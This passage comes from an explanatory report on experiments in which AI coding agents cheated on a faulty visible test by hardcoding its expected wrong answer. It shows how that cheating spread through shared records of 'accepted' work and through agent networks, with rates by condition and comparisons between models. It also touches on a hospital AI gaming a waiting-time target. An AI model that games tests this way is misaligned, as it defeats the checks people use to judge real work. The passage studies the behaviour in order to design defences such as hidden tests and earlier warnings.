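Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade special code for particular tests and allowed agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that input. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

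These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

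The last two rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated. As a regulator, the reviewer detected the error and labelled it correctly, but the code stayed in the record, where the next agent could see how to pass the faulty test.

Cheating could also start without an example. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence.

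Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. No work was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, growing by an average of about 40% per round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

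The difference between neighbours is weaker evidence of copying than the results of the experiments that changed only a label, because agents in the same network may all have had a problem on which cheating was easy. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%, so some agents may have worked out the cheat themselves. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

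The habit of cheating lasted longer within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Honest agents could supply some negative feedback. In the networks, their warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. Timing mattered in a smaller experiment. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before then.

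The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may reflect differences in training, though Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary work.

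Positive feedback is not always a fault. During childbirth, contractions trigger the release of a hormone that strengthens them, and the loop ends when the baby is born. The loop created by a cheat in a shared record has no natural end, so engineers have to provide one, perhaps by removing rejected work from the record, which Vaid suggests testing.

### What engineering can and cannot settle

Engineering could reduce most of these mismatches. Independent scores make a proxy harder to exploit, protected logs make tampering harder, and delays or approvals give people time to stop an irreversible act. Hidden tests and early warnings can slow the spread of cheating. These measures require people to agree on which harms to prevent, but not on what an AI system should ultimately pursue.

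Improving the feedback loop can't settle what a limit should protect or whether a machine should have a stake in its own survival, because these are choices of objective. The missing dial is partly a technical problem and partly a choice of this kind. Better training could make a model's behaviour more consistent, and better measurements could show where it fails, but someone still has to decide what consistent behaviour should aim at.

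Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to keep the average waiting time below an hour, and the system succeeds by putting minor cases first. A faster sensor or a stronger correction would only help it meet the same target. The hospital is in control only if its staff can see that seriously ill patients are waiting too long and change what the system measures.
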